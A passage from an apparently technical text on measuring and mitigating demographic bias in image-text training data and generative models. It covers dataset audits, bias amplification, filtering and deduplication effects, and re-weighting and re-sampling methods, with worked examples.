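To measure associations, the researchers collected images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "fraud" and "suspect". They compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset, leaving out images with unclear or mixed labels:

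Δ = (share among images with the words / share in the dataset) − 1

In the engineers-and-nurses dataset, women are 40% of the images but 20% of the engineers, so Δ for women and engineering is 0.2/0.4 − 1 = −0.5, or −50%. Δ is another way of writing pointwise mutual information, since PMI = log₂(1 + Δ), which again gives −1 for women engineers.

| Group | Relative change with crime words (Δ) | Equivalent PMI |
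|---|---|---|
| Men | +57% | 0.65 |
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 1.61 |
| Black | +51% | 0.59 |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 0.26 |
| Latino | +19% | 0.25 |
| South Asian | +13% | 0.18 |
| White | −22% | −0.36 |
| East Asian | −22% | −0.36 |

Middle Eastern people thus appear with crime words about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict. However, percentage increases for large and small groups are not directly comparable. No share can exceed 100%, so the share of a group that makes up 54.5% of the images can rise by at most 83%, while that of a group with 2% could rise by 4,900%. The 57% rise for men is very high relative to that limit. If men made up 54.5% of the dataset's images, they would appear in about 86% of the images with crime words.

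A picture with a crime word in its caption may show a lawyer, a victim or an actor rather than a criminal. The list also includes words with innocent meanings, such as "battery" and "poaching". Nobody checked how often each case occurs, but the pairing can still affect training, whatever the reason for it.

Other measures show the same pattern for some groups. Among captions with emotional wording, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people. On a test for hateful language, however, captions for images of women scored worse than those for men, partly because the test reacted to sexual content. An auditor who measured only emotional wording would have concluded that the dataset treats women better than men.

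Crime words and sentiment cover only the associations that an auditor thinks of in advance. To look for others, Girrbach and colleagues used InternVL3 to write a description of each person. They grouped the descriptions by topic using sparse autoencoders, networks that break text into recurring features, and calculated the PMI between each topic and each of 14 combinations of race and gender. Weapons and the military ranked high for Middle Eastern men, basketball for Black men, and pregnancy and flowers for White women.

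These results can suggest what to investigate, but they are less useful as measurements because the descriptions came from a model with its own biases and some of the topics are plainly mistakes. "Java (programming language)" ranked high for Southeast Asians because of the Indonesian island, and the researchers could not explain why "volcanic eruption" ranked high for Black women.

### Whether the data predict the model's bias

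With labels for the whole dataset, Girrbach and colleagues could check whether its skews reappear in models. They took more than 2,000 words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". To measure the data's bias for each word, they found the images whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only men or only women, and calculated the percentage that showed women.

To measure CLIP's bias for a word c, the researchers took the similarity scores it gave the word when paired with pictures of women and with pictures of men:

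d(c) = (mean similarity to women − mean similarity to men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

For the image generator Stable Diffusion, they requested pictures of each category and counted the share that showed women.

They then fitted a straight line that predicts the model's gender bias for each word from the data's bias, measured by counting who appears with that word. For CLIP, the line accounted for 57 to 71% of the variation across words (the fit's R²), depending on which pictures they used to represent men and women. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, which were trained on parts of a larger but similar dataset, LAION-5B, the figures were 64% and 63%. More flexible curves added only one to three percentage points.

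R² measures how well the line fits, so this result doesn't mean that 60 to 70% of the bias comes from the data. A model's results can fit the line perfectly even if the model exaggerates every skew. If women make up 40%, 50% and 60% of the training images for three occupations, and 30%, 50% and 70% of the generated ones, R² is 1 even though the model has doubled both imbalances. The fit was also much weaker within narrower sets of words, such as crime words or personality traits.

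The equivalent test for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White. The researchers therefore couldn't measure the effect of the scarcity that the audit had found.

All these results are correlations, because the researchers didn't change the data and retrain the models, so something else could contribute to both sides. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, point out that Stable Diffusion interprets prompts with a component from OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is not public. That component may have learned the same stereotypes from other web pages. Shared labelling errors could also inflate the correlation. A labelling model that takes an apron as a sign of a woman will make that mistake in both training and generated images.

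Experiments that change the data provide stronger evidence that the data cause some of the bias. The CLIP models that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained on balanced data, described earlier, became less biased. *Data Matters Most* compares OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, an open version that has the same training objective but was trained on different data, LAION. A larger image encoder reduced gender skew in CLIP but increased both gender and racial skew in OpenCLIP, so the effect of model size appears to depend on the data. This comparison is less controlled, however, because the two datasets differ in many ways besides who appears in them.

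### Whether models amplify the data's bias

A strong correlation leaves open whether the output is more skewed than the data. Seshadri and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion and 62 occupations. For each occupation, they sampled 500 training images whose captions mentioned it, and generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They measured amplification with this formula:

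A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those the model generated, so the amplification is A = |G − 50| − |T − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. Amplification averaged 12.57 points across all occupations and prompts.

The formula measures distance from an equal split, so it can't detect a reversal. If women made up 30% of the training images and 70% of the generated ones, A would be zero. Seshadri and colleagues therefore left out occupations where the skew changed direction.

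They then showed that most of the 12.57 points came from a mismatch between their prompts and the training captions. The prompts never mentioned gender, but 59.5% of the captions did, and captions tend to mention it when the person's gender is unusual for the job. Captions gave the gender of 68% of female mechanics but 30% of male ones. Among engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, women made up about 10%, the same as in the generated images.

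Suppose that in the engineers-and-nurses dataset, 75 of the 100 captions for women engineers contain "female engineer", and none of the 400 captions for men mentions gender. That leaves 425 captions that use only "engineer", and 25 of them (5.9%) belong to women. A model that copied this pattern exactly would draw women 5.9% of the time when a user asked for "an engineer". The formula gives 14.1 points of amplification if the baseline is all 500 engineers, of whom 20% are women, but none if the baseline is the 425 matching images.

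Seshadri and colleagues repeated their measurement with training captions that were closer to the prompts, and finally used the training captions themselves as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification, percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
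| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

The final figure is low partly because many of those captions specify which gender to draw. It is 2.05 points for captions that don't. Amplification also varied with the wording of the prompt. With similar captions and no gender words, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" someone in the occupation and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" them.

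Some writers still present the uncorrected figure as a fact about the model. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, uses the drop in the share of engineers who are women, from 25% to 10%, as its example of amplification without mentioning the captions.

The correction changes the explanation, but a user who asks for an engineer still gets a woman only 10% of the time. The correction also affects which pictures a developer should add. Pictures captioned "female engineer" would raise the percentage of women in the training data, but they might do little for prompts that say only "engineer". Pictures of women captioned just "engineer" would probably help more.

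As with the temperature of a language model, sampling settings alone can change how skewed an image generator's output is. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, found that these settings can reduce a bias as well as amplify it. The generators they studied start from random noise and remove it step by step. At each step, a setting called the guidance scale, w, controls how strongly the prompt steers the result:

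guided direction = direction with prompt + w × (direction with prompt − direction without prompt)

Higher guidance (a larger w) pushes images towards what is most typical of the prompt. In a dataset where most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men, the generated images were less skewed than the data at low guidance and more skewed at high guidance. The number of steps also affected the skew. When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for portraits of lawyers, the share who looked male ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, and it kept rising with more steps after image quality had levelled off.

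Some of the amplification remaining in Seshadri and colleagues' results could come from settings like these, so an amplification figure is incomplete without the training captions, prompts and generator settings used to produce it.

### What filtering and deduplication remove

Before anyone audited LAION-400M, its creators had used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each caption matched its image and discarded pairs that scored below 0.3. An audit of the published dataset can't show who appeared in the discarded pairs.

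*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined the same kind of filter on CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image–text pairs, where the standard setting keeps the top-scoring 30%. The filter was more likely to discard data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries. Some of these groups were already scarce. If a group accounts for 5% of the pairs, and the filter keeps 20% of that group's pairs but 30% overall, the group's share falls to 3.3%. Developers then train new models on the filtered data, so one version of CLIP partly determines what later models are trained on.

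Deduplication, which removes repeated or nearly identical images to save training time, can raise or lower a group's share of the dataset. If half of the 400 pictures of male engineers in the invented dataset were near-copies, removing them would raise women's share of the engineers from 20% to 33%. If instead half of the 100 pictures of women were near-copies, removing them would lower that share to 11%.

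In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues tested SemDeDup, a common method for removing near-duplicates, on LAION-400M. SemDeDup uses CLIP to sort images into 50,000 clusters of similar pictures. Within each cluster, it finds groups of near-duplicates and keeps only the picture in each group that is furthest from the cluster's centre. The researchers set it to remove half of the dataset.

Their alternative, FairDeDup, changes only which picture the software keeps. The user supplies descriptions of groups, and the researchers used 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. Within each cluster, the software tracks how closely the pictures kept so far match each description. From the next set of near-duplicates, it keeps the picture that best matches the description with the weakest matches so far. If the pictures kept from a cluster of doctors are mostly of men, the software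 will favour a picture of a woman.

The researchers trained CLIP models on the full dataset and on the two half-size versions. All three scored almost the same on a standard recognition test, at 89.9% for the full dataset and 89.7% for each half-size version. They then used FACET, a set of human-labelled photographs, to test how well the models recognised 52 occupations and other roles. The table shows the gap between groups in the share of pictures each model recognised correctly.

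| Groups compared | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine appearance, average gap | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Masculine and feminine appearance, largest gap | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Lighter and darker skin, average gap | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Middle-aged and older, average gap | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average gap | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |

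SemDeDup widened the gender gaps, and FairDeDup reversed some or all of that. But the average gap between middle-aged and younger people was larger with FairDeDup than with either alternative. The researchers appear to have trained one model per dataset, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Still, unlike the correlations above, this experiment changed the data and retrained the model.

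A separate test on FACET's pictures measured who remained after deduplication. The share of people with a feminine, non-binary or other gender label fell from 32.92% to 31.91% with SemDeDup, and to 32.29% with FairDeDup. The change is small, and FairDeDup avoided a little over a third of the loss. Its effect is limited partly because it treats each cluster separately. If CLIP puts male and female dancers in different clusters, FairDeDup can't balance them when choosing which images to keep.

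Filters for sexual and violent images are harder to relax because some of what they remove is illegal. Hong and colleagues recount that Thiel identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, and that this led to the dataset's withdrawal in December 2023. Some developers now filter very cautiously. *MONET* (2026), for example, describes a dataset whose developers removed every image that any one of three classifiers flagged as unsafe.

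Removing an image if any of the three classifiers flags it catches more harmful images, but it also removes more harmless ones. Suppose each classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless pictures of women and 1% of harmless pictures of men, and the mistakes are independent. Together, the three would remove 5.9% of the harmless pictures of women and 3.0% of those of men. MONET's classifiers removed only about 1% of all images, so the effect on the overall shares of women and men is probably small, though it could be larger for subjects such as swimming or breastfeeding.

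According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), images of women made up a disproportionate share of what its broad sexual-content filter removed. OpenAI gives two possible causes: the web may contain more sexualised images of women, and the filter may have learned a bias of its own. To reduce this imbalance in the image generator DALL-E 3, the company relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual content and hate symbols. For DALL-E 2, it had instead re-weighted the images that remained after filtering.

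OpenAI's account of the change gives no figures for women's share of the data before and after, so the size of the effect is unknown. By default, DALL-E 3 produced a disproportionate number of images of people who looked White, female and young. The looser filters may have contributed to the number of women, but OpenAI didn't report a test that separates their effect from that of its other changes.

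## Re-weighting training examples

Re-weighting makes some training examples count more in the loss and others count less, while the examples themselves stay the same. In ordinary training, the loss is the average error over all n examples. In re-weighted training, the software first multiplies each example's error, ℓ_i, by a weight, w_i:

weighted loss = (1/n) × Σ w_i × ℓ_i

An example with a weight of 2 has the same effect on this sum as two identical examples. The engineers-and-nurses dataset has 400 engineer captions with "his" and 100 with "her", which led the language model to give "his" a probability of 0.8. With a weight of 4 on each "her" caption, the two words have equal total weight, and the best probability for "his" becomes 0.5.

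### Calculating the weights

The weight for a category of examples is its target share of the training data divided by its current share, so someone has to choose a target distribution first.

A common choice bears the names of Kamiran and Calders, who proposed it for classifiers. The target is a dataset in which group and label are independent, while each group and each label keeps its overall share. Under independence, examples with a given group and label would make up P(group) × P(label) of the data, so the weight is:

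w(group, label) = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the formula with ten candidates for promotion in a fire department. Three of the ten were Hispanic and six were promoted, so if promotion were independent of ethnicity, the expected number of promoted Hispanic candidates would be 0.3 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.8. Only one Hispanic candidate was promoted, so that candidate gets a weight of 1.8 / 1 = 1.8.

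Generative training data has no such decision to use as the label, but a developer can use something else that appears with a group, such as an occupation. In the invented dataset, men make up 0.6 of the pictures and engineers 0.5, so if gender and occupation were independent, male engineers would make up 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Their actual share is 0.4, so their weight is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The table also gives the weights that would make all four cells equal instead.

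| | Pictures | Kamiran–Calders weight | Weighted count | Equal-cells weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male engineers | 400 | 0.75 | 300 | 0.625 | 250 |
| Female engineers | 100 | 2 | 200 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Male nurses | 200 | 1.5 | 300 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Female nurses | 300 | 0.667 | 200 | 0.833 | 250 |

The Kamiran–Calders weights make both occupations 60% male and 40% female. Half of the men and half of the women are now engineers, so the association bias falls from 0.417 to zero. The representation bias, measured against an equal target, is still 0.10 because the formula preserves each group's total. The equal-cells weights remove both biases.

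Developers can also choose a target other than these two. For example, to simulate a workforce in which half the people are engineers and a quarter of those engineers are women, a developer would set the target for female engineers at 0.125, which gives a weight of 0.125/0.1 = 1.25.

A weight applies to a whole example, which limits what it can correct. If a news article names 40 men and two women, raising its weight amplifies the mentions of both by the same factor. If most of the 100 pictures of female engineers came from one company's recruitment brochure, a weight of 2.5 would also make the brochure's lighting and office furniture more prominent.

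The number of weights also grows quickly as attributes are added. A two-group attribute and a two-value label need four weights, and each additional two-group attribute doubles that number. The LAION-400M audit used seven race categories, two genders and more than 2,000 words for social categories, which would make at least 28,000 combinations. Many would contain few or no pictures, and re-weighting has no effect on the empty ones.

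### How much data the weights leave

Unequal weights make the training signal noisier, because more of it depends on fewer examples. Effective sample size estimates the loss:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If every weight is 1, the effective sample size equals the number of examples. The Kamiran–Calders weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 1,208, so their effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,208, or about 828. For the equal-cells weights it is about 768, so an average calculated with them is roughly as noisy as an unweighted average over 768 pictures.

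That loss is modest, but it grows steeply when a cell is very small. If the dataset had 490 male engineers and only 10 female ones, equalizing the cells would mean giving each picture of a female engineer a weight of 25. The effective sample size would then fall from 1,000 pictures to about 145.

A statistic for the whole dataset can look reassuring even when one group has few examples. If a dataset contains 100 pictures of female engineers, raising their weight from 1 to 2.5 doesn't add any new pictures. A model trained on the weighted data may generate women more often but still repeat the same few faces and poses.

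Developers can limit the noise by making the weights less extreme. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) notes that practitioners often raise weights to a power between 0 and 1, and that several earlier studies found one half to be a robust choice. Taking the square root of the equal-cells weights raises the effective sample size from 768 to 944, which makes training steadier. But it also corrects less of the imbalance, since women then make up 33% of the weighted engineers instead of 50%.

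### Weights without group labels

The formulas above require a group label for every example. For pictures, that usually means using software to guess people's gender or race from their appearance, which produces errors and draws objections. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover et al., 2019) avoids individual labels by using a second, smaller dataset, called the reference dataset, that already has the desired balance.

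They first train a classifier to tell which of the two datasets a picture came from. Let c be the probability it gives to the reference dataset. Pictures of a kind that is scarce in the skewed data but common in the reference data get a high c. The odds, adjusted for the sizes of the two datasets, become the weight:

w = (size of skewed dataset / size of reference dataset) × c / (1 − c)

Suppose the reference dataset for the engineers and nurses has 100 pictures, 25 in each cell. It then has 25 female engineers to the skewed dataset's 100, so an ideal classifier that distinguished pictures only by gender and occupation would give each of them c = 25/125 = 0.2. The odds are 0.25, and multiplying by 1,000/100 gives a weight of 2.5. This equals the equal-cells weight, although the classifier never received gender or occupation labels. Statisticians call the method density-ratio weighting because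 w estimates how many times as dense such pictures are in the reference data as in the skewed data.

Choi and colleagues tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They made a skewed dataset that was 90% female and a balanced reference dataset between 10% and 100% as large. They trained an image generator on both datasets together, giving each reference picture a weight of 1. The generator was a generative adversarial network, an older design in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones.

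The method brought the generated gender shares an average of 49.3% closer to the reference shares than giving all pictures equal weight did. With a skewed dataset that was 80% female, the improvement was 23.9%. In the paper's sample images, 67% of the faces from an unweighted generator looked female, compared with 52% of the 100 faces from a weighted one. The weighted generator's images were slightly lower in quality. Training on the reference dataset alone failed to produce recognisable faces, so the skewed data was still needed.

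The method corrects for every difference the classifier can find between the two datasets, including differences that have nothing to do with the people in the pictures. If the reference pictures came from a photographic studio and the skewed ones from the web, the classifier would learn to recognise studio lighting, and well-lit pictures would get higher weights. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem because both of their datasets came from CelebA and differed only in the attributes they had chosen to skew. Someone also has to check that the reference dataset is balanced, so the method reduces the need to know people's gender or race but doesn't remove it.

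They recommend checking that the classifier's probabilities are accurate on pictures it hasn't seen, since an overconfident classifier produces extreme weights. A few heavily weighted pictures can also dominate one of the small batches used in training. Rescaling the weights within each batch may help, though the problem did not arise in their experiments.

### How OpenAI re-weighted the data for DALL-E 2

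OpenAI used a version of this method for its image generator DALL-E 2. The model is now obsolete, but the case is unusually well documented for a commercial product. The company had filtered violent and sexual images out of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It set the filters to catch nearly all such images, and they removed about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless.

To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more images of men than of women, and the filtered model generated almost only men. The company then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

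If 86% of the mentions of women and 94% of the mentions of men remain, restoring the original ratio requires giving the pictures of women roughly 9% more weight (0.94/0.86 = 1.09).

OpenAI used a classifier to calculate the weights rather than setting them for women directly. It trained the classifier on equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets to estimate which dataset a picture came from. A picture's weight was the probability of "unfiltered" divided by the probability of "filtered", so a picture with a 0.8 probability of "unfiltered" had a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

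The classifier had to be fairly crude so that it would recognise broad kinds of picture that the filters had made less common, without learning exactly which pictures they rejected. OpenAI used a linear probe, a single layer of weights and sums, on top of a small CLIP model.

If the filters keep a fraction K of all pictures, each surviving picture is 1/K times as common in the filtered data as in the unfiltered data. Because this ratio is the same for every surviving picture, a perfect classifier would give them all the same weight and correct nothing. A cruder classifier averages over similar pictures, including some that the filters removed, so it gives more weight to survivors from categories that lost the largest share of their pictures.

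OpenAI then continued training the filtered model with these weights. On the biased examples OpenAI had found earlier, the model's output became much closer to the unfiltered model's. When OpenAI recounted the caption words, multiplying each occurrence by its picture's weight, the changes in how often "woman" and "man" appeared both shrank to about 1%.

The recount is good evidence that the weights balanced the data, but it doesn't measure the images the model generates. OpenAI published no figures for the share of women in those images. It also aimed only to undo the effect of the filters, and left the bias in the original web data for other work. The unfiltered model had generated mostly men as chief executives, so a model with a perfect correction would have done so too.

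### When re-weighting harms a group

The Kamiran–Calders formula treats any difference between groups as something to remove. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the difference is real. They simulated patients, some of whom had an illness, and trained classifiers to identify those who had it, both with and without the weights. They ran this simulation 3,000 times for each of six combinations of group size and illness rate, with 10,000 simulated patients per run.

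The harm was greatest when the smaller group had the higher rate of illness. In that case, the smaller group made up 20% of the patients, and 13.5% of its members had the illness, compared with 10% of the larger group. The overall rate was therefore 10.7%.

Within a group, the formula simplifies to P(label) / P(label | group). An ill member of the minority gets a weight of 10.7/13.5 = 0.79, and a healthy member gets 89.3/86.5 = 1.03. The classifier trained with these weights underestimates how common illness is in the minority. In the study's logistic regression, the predicted odds of illness fall by about 23% for each member of the minority. An estimated probability of 50% drops to about 43%, below the cut-off for a positive result.

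Re-weighting improved the usual fairness measures. It narrowed the gap between the two groups' miss rates (the share of ill people the classifier failed to identify) from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. But about three quarters of that narrowing came from the minority group's miss rate rising from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group.

After re-weighting, the minority's miss rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points with all six types of classifier that Ionescu and colleagues tested. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so someone who checked only accuracy and the gap between groups would have thought the re-weighting had worked. With a decision tree, the weights turned a gap of 0.3 points into one of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

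Group size matters because the largest group has the most influence on the overall rate. When the group with the higher rate was the majority, its rate was already close to the overall rate, and its miss rate rose by only 2.0 points.

Ionescu and colleagues simulated accurate records, but they also explain how re-weighting may help when records are inaccurate. Women from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened for postpartum depression, so the records may miss many of their cases. A group with a high true rate can then appear to have a low one. The weights raise that group's predicted risk, which may partly correct the error. Because the formula gives the same weights for the same recorded numbers, whatever the cause of the difference between groups, a developer needs outside knowledge of how the records were produced.

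Saini and colleagues searched for weights instead of calculating them. Their genetic algorithm starts with random sets of weights, trains a model with each, and repeatedly combines and alters the sets that do best on accuracy and fairness. They compared it with the Kamiran–Calders weights and with no weighting on 11 datasets.

The evolved weights gave significantly better combinations of accuracy and fairness than both alternatives on 10 of the 11 datasets when the fairness measure was demographic parity (equal rates of favourable outcomes), but on only two when it was based on missed cases. Across all the datasets, the Kamiran–Calders weights were not significantly better than no weighting. The comparison somewhat favours the evolved weights, because the score is higher when a method offers a wider choice of trade-offs, and only the genetic algorithm tried different weights.

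The success on demographic parity is also less impressive than it looks, because the gap between groups can shrink without making anyone better off. Saini and colleagues give an example with six people in which the classifier accepts nobody from group A and 75% of group B. After re-weighting, it still accepts nobody from group A and accepts only 25% of group B, which reduces the gap from 75 to 25 percentage points with no change in accuracy. The search also needed 1,000 evaluations of different weights for each split of a dataset. That is practical for the small models in the study but would take far too much computation for pretraining a large generative model.

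Both studies used only classifiers, which can miss a case, whereas a generator that creates synthetic patients cannot. But the arithmetic of the weights is the same for both kinds of model. The weights move each group's rate towards the overall rate, and a smaller group's rate usually moves further. In the engineers-and-nurses dataset, the share of women who are engineers rises by 25 percentage points, from 25% to 50%, while the share of men who are engineers falls by 16.7 points.

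Whether that is an improvement depends on the model's purpose. It may suit an image generator for advertising. But if a hospital trained a model to write realistic fictional patient records, the same weights could make an illness look less common in a minority than it is, and an average quality score might not reveal the error. The findings apply more directly to a chatbot trained on weighted examples to choose between applicants.

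### Why weights can lose their effect

Weights matter when a model can't classify every training example correctly, because it has to accept more error on some examples to reduce error on others. A large neural network may not face this trade-off. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that if a network can classify all of its training examples correctly, the effect of the weights fades as training continues.

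In one experiment, researchers trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 pictures of each, weighting the examples from 256 to 1 in favour of one animal to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number no longer clearly depended on the weights in networks without extra constraints.

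Weights have little effect once the network classifies every picture correctly and confidently, because each error is then close to zero and stays small even when multiplied by 256. Further training still adjusts the boundary between the classes, but mathematical results for simpler, linear networks show that the boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Its final position depends on where those examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

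The fading isn't inevitable. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that earlier demonstrations all used losses with an exponential tail, which shrink exponentially as the model becomes more confident of a correct answer. The standard loss for classifiers is one of these, but other losses may behave differently.

The effect of the weights can also take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, networks with extreme weights needed more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers usually stop after three or four, when the weights still have an effect. The drawback is that the strength of the correction then depends on both the weights and when training stops.

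Zhao and Thrampoulidis examined why weights help early in training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network had learned to separate the two common digits by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits only at step 183. With weights, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70. In the simplified model they analysed mathematically, the weights changed the order and speed of learning but not the final result.

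Byrd and Lipton found that two common training techniques, an L2 penalty and batch normalization, preserve some of the effect of re-weighting. An L2 penalty adds the squares of the model's parameters to the loss, which discourages the very large values that go with extreme confidence. Batch normalization rescales the values passing between a network's layers, but they could not establish why this helps. Dropout, another common method of preventing overfitting, did not help. Removing examples instead of giving them less weight clearly changed the networks' predictions.

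### Training for the worst-off group

Fixed weights can also be wrong because the scarcest group is not always the one that the model handles worst. Group-robust training responds to the errors themselves. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

group-robust loss = max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

In effect, the weights change during training to focus on the group for which the model performs worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested this on the CelebA portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men, so a network could do well on average by associating blond hair with women.

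| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all training data fitted | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group-robust, all training data fitted | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong L2 penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group-robust, strong L2 penalty | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Group-robust, stopped early | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Group-robust training made no difference when the network fitted the training data perfectly, because the loss was then close to zero for every group. Combined with a strong L2 penalty or early stopping, it more than doubled the worst group's accuracy and lowered average accuracy by two or three percentage points. Without group-robust training, the penalty and early stopping made the worst group's results worse. The best settings also varied by task. For a BERT model on a language test, early stopping helped but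 a stronger L2 penalty did not.

Group-robust training can push a generator toward a target that the developer may not have intended. For example, a model might complete "an engineer at" with "his" or "her", with captions for men and for women as the two groups. If the model gives "his" the probability q, the loss is −ln q for the men's captions and −ln(1 − q) for the women's. Group-robust training minimizes the larger loss, which is lowest at q = 0.5 whether the dataset has 100 female engineers or 10. This trains the model toward an equal split, even if the developer wanted it to match the workforce.

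### Whether weights work in generative models

The effect of weights probably lasts longer in generators than in the cat-and-dog classifiers. A picture of a cat has one correct label, but "an engineer at" can continue with either "his" or "her". The model can't predict both with certainty, so its loss on that word never reaches zero, and the weights continue to determine which probabilities minimize it. Sagawa and colleagues also mention generative models as ones that cannot approach zero training loss.

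The argument applies only where the model is uncertain. If a caption begins "Maria Lopez, an engineer, at", the name makes "her" almost certain, so extra weight on that word changes little. A model that sees a small dataset many times may also memorise whole captions, including the pronouns. Weights should therefore have the most effect on vague prompts such as "an engineer", where skewed output is also most noticeable.

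Choi and colleagues' work on portraits and OpenAI's work on DALL-E 2 support this expectation, since re-weighting changed what the generator produced in both cases. However, neither involved a current system, and OpenAI's evidence about the images themselves was informal.

Re-weighting may leave some problems unfixed, as a newer test shows. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied Kamiran–Calders weights to four deep networks that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Two of the networks use attention, the central mechanism in modern language models, but they output the probability of a correct answer rather than text. One of the two datasets held 15.9 million answers to mathematics questions.

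All four networks made less accurate predictions for students from poorer families. ABROCA measures this difference as the area between two groups' curves of true positive rate against false positive rate, and is 0 when the curves are identical. ABROCA was 0.018 for three of the networks and 0.023 for the most accurate one. Re-weighting left all four values unchanged to three decimal places.

Dang and colleagues conclude that re-weighting is unreliable, but their choice of measure may explain part of the result. Kamiran–Calders weights mainly raise or lower a group's scores, as in the illness simulation. ABROCA compares curves that depend only on how well the model ranks students within each group, and raising every score in a group by the same amount doesn't change that ranking. The test is therefore evidence that weights don't improve the quality of predictions for a badly served group,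 but weaker evidence that they can't change how often a model gives each answer. A developer whose model works poorly for some users probably needs more or better data from them.

In image generators, the guidance scale also affects who appears in the output. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a correction that works at one scale may not work at another. Weights that produce equal numbers of men and women at a low scale could still produce mostly men at a higher one. Developers therefore have to check the generated images at each setting users can choose, even if the weighted training data matches the target exactly.

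## Re-sampling a dataset to balance it

Re-sampling changes how often each training example appears. Over-sampling repeats examples from scarce groups, and under-sampling drops examples from common ones. Like re-weighting, both need a target distribution, but they change the list of examples rather than the loss.

In the engineers-and-nurses dataset, the smallest cell holds 100 female engineers and the largest holds 400 male engineers. A developer who wants equal cells can cut every cell to 100, raise every cell to 400, or choose a number in between.

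| | Male engineers | Female engineers | Male nurses | Female nurses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Under-sampled | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Over-sampled | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Mixed | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |

Under-sampling discards 600 pictures, half of which show male engineers. Over-sampling discards nothing, but each picture of a female engineer appears four times in every pass through the data, and each picture of a male nurse appears twice. All three versions reduce both representation bias and association bias to zero.

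### How re-sampling compares with re-weighting

On average, re-sampling and re-weighting have the same effect on the loss. With the equal-cells weights, each picture of a female engineer has a weight of 2.5 out of a total of 1,000, or 0.25%. In the over-sampled dataset, the same picture appears four times among 1,600 pictures, which is also 0.25%. Under-sampling matches these weights only when averaged over every possible choice of pictures to drop. A real training run uses one such choice, so the 300 discarded pictures of male engineers contribute nothing to it.

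The methods differ more in practice because training uses small batches. A random batch of ten pictures from the original dataset has a 35% chance of containing no female engineers. Re-weighting leaves that chance unchanged but makes the correction to the model larger when one does appear. In the over-sampled dataset the chance is about 6%, so the corrections are smaller and more regular.

Dropping examples can also work where weights fade, as Byrd and Lipton's cat-and-dog experiments showed. Over-sampling probably fades much as weights do.

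### What repetition and deletion cost

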